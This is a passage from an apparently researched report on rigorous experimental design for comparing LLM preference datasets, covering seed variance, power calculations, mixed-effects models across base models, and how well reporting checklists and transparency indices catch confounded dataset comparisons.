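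For preference data, a practical compromise is to train on every dataset with the same small grid of settings, such as three learning rates, and report all the results. If one dataset gives the best result at every learning rate, the choice among those rates doesn't affect which dataset comes first. If the order changes, the ranking holds only for particular settings, and readers need to know which. The statistical analysis can also account for this variation. *DECoVaC* (2019), which proposes a design for machine-learning experiments, treats the choice of settings as a source of random variation alongside the seed. The estimated effect of a dataset is then its average effect over the settings tried, and the uncertainty includes how much that effect varies between settings.

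### Null controls and suitable tests

The right null control depends on the claim. To test a claim about labels, the control should use random labels on the same pairs, and to test a claim about a filter, it should remove the same number of pairs at random. For example, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random selection with a method for selecting the most informative pairs in online DPO, where the model keeps producing new responses during training.

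The tests need as much thought as the training. Hu and colleagues removed overlaps between their training data and their benchmarks, and experimenters can check the prompts and responses in a preference dataset the same way. This check can't detect test material in the base model's pretraining data, so at least some tests should be newer than every base model in the experiment.

Results from He and colleagues show why relying on a single kind of test is risky. Ordinary preference pairs raised scores on Arena-Hard, which a language model judges, from 13.8 to 30.2, but barely changed scores on LiveBench, a set of recent questions with fixed answers. Later improvements to the data added 8.7 points on Arena-Hard and 2.3 on LiveBench. The pairs may have improved conversation more than reasoning, or the judge may have scored the new style higher regardless of quality. An experiment with only Arena-Hard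 would have shown a large effect without revealing this ambiguity.

Changing a test's format can reveal even more. Liu and colleagues trained models on survey questions with numbered answer options. When they reversed the order of the options, the models' apparent leanings also reversed in most cases, so training on more answers from one party made a model agree with that party less. The models had partly learned to prefer certain numbers. So a dataset can have a large, repeatable effect on a test without teaching the model what the dataset's designers intended.

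### How much results vary between seeds

Two training runs with the same data, checkpoint and settings still give different scores when their random seeds differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of SFT and reinforcement learning, measures this variation by repeating runs with different seeds, which change the order of the data and the starting values of the small added weights in LoRA training. The variation was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions. Hu and colleagues' significance tests account for the number of questions but not for variation between training runs.

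Papers also use "seeds" to mean the random seeds for sampling answers from a finished model. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports DPO results over five seeds of this kind, which don't show how much the score would change if the team trained the model again.

Few papers report repeated runs of preference training. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) repeated DPO with three seeds, and Liu and colleagues did the same for SFT followed by DPO. *CaveBench* includes two runs each of SimPO and KTO. *QLPO* (2026) provides comparable figures for reinforcement learning with GRPO.

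| Source | Training | Runs per condition | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | DPO | 3 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | SFT, then DPO | 3 | 1.2–2.3 |
| *CaveBench* | SimPO | 2 | 0.0 |
| *CaveBench* | KTO | 2 | 1.8 |
| *QLPO* | GRPO | 3 | 0.5–0.7 |

The figures differ partly because they come from different tests. Liu and colleagues' measure appears to rest on about 100 questions, so a single changed answer moves it by about a point. The GRPO figures average five benchmarks, which smooths out some of the variation. The zero for SimPO is a coincidence of rounding and averaging. Both runs scored 57.2% overall, but 57.0% and 55.0% on one group of questions.

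Smaller training sets also tend to give noisier results. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), which trains a small text classifier, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.59 points with 20% of the data and 0.73 with 50%. With all the data, four runs fell within 0.1 points of one another. Researchers who shrink their datasets to save money should therefore measure the variation between seeds at the smaller size.

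### How many runs an experiment needs

Suppose researchers train *n* models on each of two datasets, and scores have a standard deviation of σ between seeds. The average score for each dataset has a variance of σ²/*n*, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/*n* and a standard error of σ√(2/*n*).

By the usual 5% standard, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that threshold in 80% of experiments, the true difference δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

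$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Djuhera and colleagues found a gap of 1.17 points between TuluDPO and UltraFeedback on Qwen. They didn't repeat their runs, so σ has to be assumed. The gap between the two datasets was 1.40 points larger on Llama than on Qwen. Detecting an interaction like this is harder than detecting a single gap, because it is a difference between two differences. It contains the noise of four averages, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4.

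| What the experiment should detect | Runs if σ = 0.6 | Runs if σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset effect of 1.17 points | 5 per dataset (10 in total) | 12 per dataset (24 in total) |
| Interaction of 1.40 points | 6 per combination (24 in total) | 16 per combination (64 in total) |

The same reasoning applies to papers with one run per dataset. The difference between two single runs exceeds ordinary seed variation only if it is more than 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.6 points, the threshold is 1.66 points. The gap of 2.57 points between the two datasets on Llama exceeds that threshold, but the gap on Qwen doesn't.

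The accuracy of these numbers depends on the estimate of σ. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which applies the formula to speech recognition, estimates σ from six runs and warns that its results are accurate only to an order of magnitude. This is consistent with a standard calculation, which shows that with six runs the true σ could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.5 times the measured one. Because the formula squares σ, the number of runs needed could be from 0.4 to 6 times the number calculated. In one case the formula called for 94 runs per system, which the study describes as "more than anyone will train".

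The formula also assumes that the researchers know σ. If they estimate it from the same few runs, they usually need one more run per dataset. δ should be the smallest difference worth knowing about. A gap seen in a first experiment is a poor choice for δ, because people tend to follow up the gaps that chance has made larger.

Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a study of models that describe a language model's internal activity in words, ran SFT and then DPO with five seeds and calculated the gain from DPO separately for each. The average gain on one measure was 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. To compare two datasets this way, researchers would repeat the SFT stage with several seeds, then train on each dataset separately from every resulting checkpoint. Variation from SFT then affects both scores and largely cancels out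 when they are compared. Pairing helps much less if every run starts from the same checkpoint, because there is no SFT variation to remove.

### Why more seeds can't replace more base models

Repeating runs on one base model makes the estimate for that base more precise but provides no information about other bases. Hu and colleagues repeated their mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and found that gains on mathematics exceeded gains on other tasks by 5.06 points, compared with 4.94 on the original checkpoint. They concluded that the pattern is consistent across base models. But performance on the other tasks fell by 1.81 points on the original checkpoint and rose by 1.41 on Llama, a difference that more seeds on either base alone would not have revealed.

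Statisticians describe such experiments with a linear mixed-effects model, which *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) presents for machine learning. It separates fixed effects, which the researchers want to estimate for particular conditions, from random effects, which they treat as samples from a larger population. For preference data, the score of base *b* trained on dataset *d* with seed *s* is

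$$Y_{bds} = \mu + \delta_d + u_b + v_{bd} + \varepsilon_{bds}$$

Here μ is the overall average and δ<sub>d</sub> is the fixed effect of the dataset. The other terms are random: *u<sub>b</sub>* is how much better or worse the base is than average, *v<sub>bd</sub>* is how well the dataset suits that base, and ε is the variation between seeds. When every base trains on both datasets, *u<sub>b</sub>* cancels out of the comparison, but *v<sub>bd</sub>* remains.

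Let τ be the standard deviation of the true difference between two datasets from one base to another. With *B* bases and *n* seeds for each combination, the estimated average difference has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{B} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{Bn}}$$

More seeds shrink only the second term, while more bases shrink both. As an example, let σ be 0.6 and τ be 1.0, roughly what the gaps of 2.57 on Llama and 1.17 on Qwen suggest. Researchers could divide 24 runs in several ways:

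| Base models | Seeds per combination | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.38 |

The design with one base also gives the most misleading error estimate. A researcher who calculated the error from its 12 seeds would get 0.24 points, which is correct for that base but about four times too small for a claim about base models in general.

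Training 12 base models with one seed each gives the best estimate of the dataset's average effect, but can't show whether a surprising result on one base is real. *DEPART* (2026) has a similar limitation. It applies a mixed-effects model to seven language models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, but leaves out the interaction between all three because one result per combination isn't enough to separate it from noise. Repeating the runs with new seeds on one or two of the 12 bases solves most of this problem.

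The model also treats the bases as independent draws from a population, which they aren't. Two Qwen models share a developer and probably much of their pretraining data, so they provide less evidence than a Qwen and an OLMo. Djuhera and colleagues found that TuluDPO beat UltraFeedback on all eight of their checkpoints. If the datasets were equally good and the checkpoints independent, the chance of either dataset winning all eight would be one in 128. The checkpoints come from six model families, and counting each family once raises the chance to one in 32. That is still decent evidence, and it didn't require repeated runs.

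A complete crossed design quickly becomes large. Liu and colleagues combined 11 mixtures of opinions, three base models and five sequences of training stages, for a total of 165 combinations per pair of social groups. This design let them compare the influence of each factor directly. The sequence of training stages had a larger effect than the choice of base model on how much the models exaggerated the majority opinion in their data.

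### A design for a small budget

Two datasets and a random-label control, trained on six base families with five seeds each, would take 90 runs. Testing three learning rates would raise that to 270. A smaller team could learn much of the same from 20:

| Runs | Use |
|---|---|
| 12 | Train six base models from different families on both datasets, once each |
| 4 | Add two seeds per dataset on one of the six |
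| 2 | Train that base on each dataset with random labels |
| 2 | Train that base on each dataset with another learning rate |

If the same dataset wins on all six bases, chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The extra seeds give a rough estimate of σ. The last four runs would reveal a large gain that doesn't depend on the labels, or a ranking that depends on the learning rate. With the same σ and τ as before, the average lead over six bases would have to be about 1.4 points to be significant, so this design would usually miss a lead as small as the one on Qwen.

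Randomly cutting both datasets to the same number of pairs matches their sizes and saves computation. He and colleagues found an overall improvement of 5.31 points with only 14,000 pairs. Training with LoRA saves more computation. Liu and colleagues compared it with full training on Qwen3-4B-Base and found the same overall pattern, but a stronger effect with full training. LoRA therefore seems suitable for finding which dataset is better, but less suitable for measuring by how much. Using a low learning rate, as Wang and colleagues did, is another way to avoid a separate search for each dataset, but they tested it only on pretraining. It might not work for DPO, since a very low learning rate could leave the model almost unchanged.

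A team that can train only one base model should use its runs for repeated seeds and a null control. The result will then be reliable for that checkpoint, and others can add a second base model later if the team releases its exact preference pairs and settings.

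## What do reporting checklists ask for, and what do they leave out?

Readers can judge whether an experiment isolated a dataset's effect only if the researchers report what the runs had in common and what differed. Several checklists and templates are meant to make such reporting routine. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that a team trains Qwen-2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, beats a published Llama-3.1-8B trained on TuluDPO by 4.43 points, and wrongly concludes that UltraFeedback is the better dataset. We can test each checklist by asking whether this team could complete it honestly and still publish that conclusion.

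### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects any submission that arrives without its checklist. The 2026 version has 16 questions, which authors answer with yes, no or n/a and a short justification. Six of them bear on claims about data:

| Question | Key wording | The hypothetical team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claims | "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope" | Yes, in the team's own opinion |
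| 4. Reproducibility | "all the information needed to reproduce the main experimental results" | Yes, both base models and both datasets are public |
| 6. Settings | "data splits, hyperparameters, how they were chosen" | Yes, in an appendix |
| 7. Significance | "error bars suitably and correctly defined" | Yes, over five training seeds |
| 12. Existing assets | "which version of the asset is used" | Yes |
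| 13. New assets | "well documented" | Not applicable, or yes if the team releases its model |

Answering Question 7 could even make the conclusion look stronger. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 points and each model has five seeds, the standard error of the difference is about 0.38, so the lead of 4.43 points is nearly 12 standard errors. The error bars would correctly show that the two models differ, but not whether the data caused the difference.

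Only question 1 could lead a reviewer to catch the mistake. The guidelines require claims to match the results, so a reviewer who noticed the two base models could object. But no question covers whether the compared models share a starting checkpoint, so the reviewer would have to notice the difference unprompted. The guidance on limitations similarly doesn't mention testing a single base model, though it suggests that authors consider whether they tested "only" a few datasets or did only a few runs.

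### Datasheets, model cards and REFORMS

NeurIPS (2021) drew on two older templates when it introduced the checklist, one for datasets and one for models. The dataset template, *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), groups its questions by stage, from why a dataset was created to how it is maintained. Its questions, as reproduced in *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024), include whether the creators kept the raw data after cleaning it and whether anything about the collection or labeling "might impact future uses".

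Both questions are useful for preference data. The raw pairs would let an outsider compare a filter with random removal, and the question about future uses is a natural place to say which model wrote the responses. But a datasheet describes only the dataset, so the hypothetical team could write an exemplary one for UltraFeedback without mentioning Qwen or Llama.

Model cards have the opposite limitation. The prompts in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) cover the model's version, training algorithm, intended use and test results, but not the model that training started from. A developer who can't give details of the training data may provide "minimal allowable information". According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the card should break down results by factors such as demographic group or the instruments used. It doesn't break them down by what went into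 training, so a complete card for the team's Qwen model could leave out Qwen's scores after training on other data.

The *Data Cards* template (2022) comes closer. It has a field for "how the dataset contributes to the model's performance", which creators fill in separately for each model. A proper answer would require training the same model with and without the dataset, or with a substitute dataset. However, the same part of the template accepts a list of models and their scores, which is all the hypothetical team has.

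REFORMS, a 2024 checklist for scientists who apply machine learning in other fields, includes questions about whether the baselines are appropriate and whether there are duplicates between the training and test data. The baseline question could expose the team's mistake if a reviewer insisted that only Qwen trained on other data is an appropriate baseline. The team could truthfully reply that Llama-3.1-8B is a popular model of similar size, but that doesn't make the comparison fair.

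### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Companies that never submit a paper don't have to complete any of these forms. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. There are 100 indicators worth one point each, and the average score was about 41. These are the results for five that affect claims about data:

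| Information disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Which models the flagship model derives from | 7 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Measured effect of safety measures added in post-training | 3 |
| Code and prompts for reproducing the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but readers can't tell how much contamination contributed to the scores. Nearly half of the companies don't disclose whether their model derives from another one.

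IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its model. But a company could earn every point without training the same model on two datasets. The indicator on safety measures comes closest to requiring an experiment, since companies earn it by measuring what a post-training step achieved. They would usually do this by comparing the model with and without that step, which can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training recipe.

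The index can also miss preference data. For public and synthetic data, companies need to name only their five largest sources by volume. Bilibili's small model was trained on 2.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data and about 100,000 preference pairs. If the pairs average 1,000 tokens each, they make up about 0.004% of the total. A company could therefore leave a public preference dataset off its list and still earn the point. A separate indicator covers data that people wrote for the company, so newly collected human preferences are more likely to be reported.

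### What the primer on reasoning data adds

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, reviewed more than 150 studies and system reports and concluded that the central unresolved question is attribution, or "when a model improves, which part of that interface changed?" By "interface" they mean everything that turns an example into feedback, including the base model, the program or judge that checks answers, and the computing budget. They mainly cover data for mathematics, code and agents, so most of their advice applies to preference data by analogy.

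The checklists propose fields to report for each kind of claim. Someone who calls a set of problems difficult should report the base model, its pass rate, the number of attempts, the temperature, the program that checked the answers and the date of the estimate. Someone who claims broad coverage should report the sources, the model that generated the answers, any teacher model, the filters and how the data was checked for test questions.

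The pass rate is the share of attempts in which a given model solves a problem. It matters because, in reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, a problem teaches nothing when all attempts in a group succeed or all fail. With a pass rate of *p* and *k* independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

When a weak model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will contain both correct and incorrect answers in 28% of cases. For a model that solves it half the time, nearly every group is mixed, and for one that solves it 99% of the time, 15% are. A dataset described as "medium difficulty" could therefore be too hard for one base model and too easy for another.

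DPO has no such groups, but a preference-data paper can report something similar. For each starting checkpoint, it could report how often the checkpoint's own responses beat those in the dataset (the measure Sun and colleagues used) and the probabilities the checkpoint gave to the chosen and rejected responses.

The primer's advice on data that need a judge applies most directly to preference pairs. Li and colleagues treat the judge as part of the dataset because a gain may reflect one judge's preferences, so they recommend releasing the judge's identity, instructions and criteria with the data. For UltraFeedback, readers could then see that GPT-4 rated the training responses and, in Zephyr's case, also graded the tests.

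These fields would put the names Qwen and Llama next to the two scores, which would make the hypothetical team's mistake easier to see. They wouldn't prevent it, because the team could fill in every field without doing another run. The primer is also a selective review that doesn't re-run any experiments, so it lists likely causes without measuring how large an effect each one has.

### Data lineage

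A dataset's lineage is the record of where it came from, including the earlier datasets it draws on, the models that wrote or judged its responses, and the filters applied to it. For example, UltraFeedback pairs could reach UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues' mixture, either directly or through TuluDPO. Comparing UltraMix with UltraFeedback therefore partly means comparing the same material before and after filtering.

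In *OpenDataArena*, Cai and colleagues traced such connections for SFT and reasoning data. AI agents read each dataset's documentation, extracted its sources, and then did the same for those sources, while people checked the uncertain links. Starting from 70 leading datasets, the team mapped 411 datasets and 941 links between them. Chains of mathematics datasets averaged about five steps, and the longest had 11. The method relies on documentation, so it misses any source that a dataset's creators didn't mention.

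Tracing lineage can reveal contamination that the latest dataset's creators don't know about. For example, Big-Math-RL-Verified includes Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems, and DeepCoder-Preview includes LiveCodeBench v5, a coding test. Anyone who builds a new dataset from either one can inherit test questions and honestly report that they added none. Both tests are among the 22 that Cai and colleagues used to rank datasets. Searching the final data for exact test questions helps, but a lineage record shows which tests to distrust even when the questions have been reworded.

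### Do checklists change what people report?

Asking companies for information apparently led those that took part in the transparency index to disclose more. The first edition, in 2023, relied on public information, and the average score was 37. For the 2024 edition, the team asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

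Wan and colleagues interpret the later drop to 41 as a loss of transparency, but the two editions differ too much to attribute the whole drop to that. The team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, altered another 36 and kept nine. The set of companies also changed, and six of the 13 did not submit reports, so the team had to search for their information. Comparing the two averages has the same weakness as comparing finished models with different bases and data. Some losses are still clear. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

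A better comparison comes from within the 2025 edition. The team sent each company its initial scores and invited a response. By the final scoring, the average had risen by 9.71 points on the same indicators for the same companies, and AI21 Labs had gained 19. The team contacted every company, so there was no control group, and part of the increase came from correcting the record or applying the criteria more consistently. Still, the increase suggests that companies disclose more in response to a specific request followed by a score than to a general call for openness.

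*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that dataset creators documented intended uses most completely, followed by their motive for making the dataset. They documented collection and processing least completely. For preference data, details of collection and processing would include who wrote the responses, who chose between them and which pairs a filter removed. The study describes common practice and can't show whether a template improves documentation.

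More disclosure also doesn't guarantee reproducibility. KnowRL could have included a good-faith yes to the NeurIPS question about settings, even though its paper and released code give different learning rates. To measure a checklist's effect on reproducibility, a conference could assign one to a random half of its papers and have outside teams re-run a sample from each half.

### Box-ticking, cost and trade secrets

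Critics of checklists argue that authors will tick boxes without thinking. *Datasheets for Datasets* anticipates this and warns that its questions are not meant as a checklist. Earlier editions of the transparency index had the same problem, because a company could earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation". The 2025 edition requires a list of the abilities that the company specifically trained for. More precise questions are a good remedy in papers too. Authors can easily answer yes to "Did you use a suitable baseline?", but to fill in a field for the starting checkpoint's score, they need a measurement. They can still enter a wrong number, but others can check it.

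A more serious objection is that isolating a dataset's effect takes extra training, which is expensive. The NeurIPS guidelines accept expense as a reason for not reporting error bars, and one company declined to take part in the transparency index because its team was too busy. But many of the most useful facts take little effort to report, such as the exact checkpoint, the number of pairs and the settings tried. The NeurIPS question about computing resources already covers whether a project needed more compute than the published experiments used, which is a rough clue to the number of failed attempts. The hypothetical team could have discovered its mistake with one more run, training Qwen on TuluDPO. A team that can't afford the extra run can still publish if it limits its claim to the model it trained.

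The third objection is that disclosure gives away trade secrets or invites lawsuits. Wan and colleagues accept that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. They also note that IBM earned every point for describing how it built its model while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and conclude that disclosure depends in large part on a company's own choice. That comparison isn't decisive, since a company selling mainly to businesses may gain more from openness and risk less. NeurIPS accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer, but expects some way for other researchers to verify the results.

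Secrecy is a much weaker reason for withholding an experiment's design than for withholding the model or data. A company that releases neither its base model nor its preference pairs can still disclose whether two models shared a starting checkpoint, how many pairs each was trained on, and how much their scores varied between seeds.

### A reporting table for preference data

The table below lists what would be most useful to report in a paper that credits its preference data for its results. The second row, the repeated seeds, and the random-label run require extra training. The rest is mostly measurements and records that a careful team would already have.

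| What to report | Error it would expose |
|---|---|
| Exact starting checkpoint, its base model and all earlier post-training | Crediting preference data with an ability that was already there |
| Score of the same checkpoint trained on a rival dataset with the same recipe | Mistaking a base effect for a dataset effect |
| Starting checkpoint's score, measured with the same prompts and grading | A gain that comes from an understated baseline |
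| Number of pairs and updates for each dataset | Mistaking more training for better pairs |
| Settings tried on each dataset, with all results | A lead that comes from tuning one dataset more carefully |
| Scores from every training seed | A lead that comes from chance |
| Score after training on the same pairs with random labels | A gain that doesn't depend on the preferences |
| Models or people that wrote the responses, chose between them and graded the tests | A gain that reflects one judge's taste, or pairs that suit only the model that wrote them |
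| Source datasets, and overlap with rival datasets and tests | Inherited test questions, or a comparison of a dataset with part of itself |
| Every base model tried, including those on which the dataset did worse | A general claim based on selected successes |
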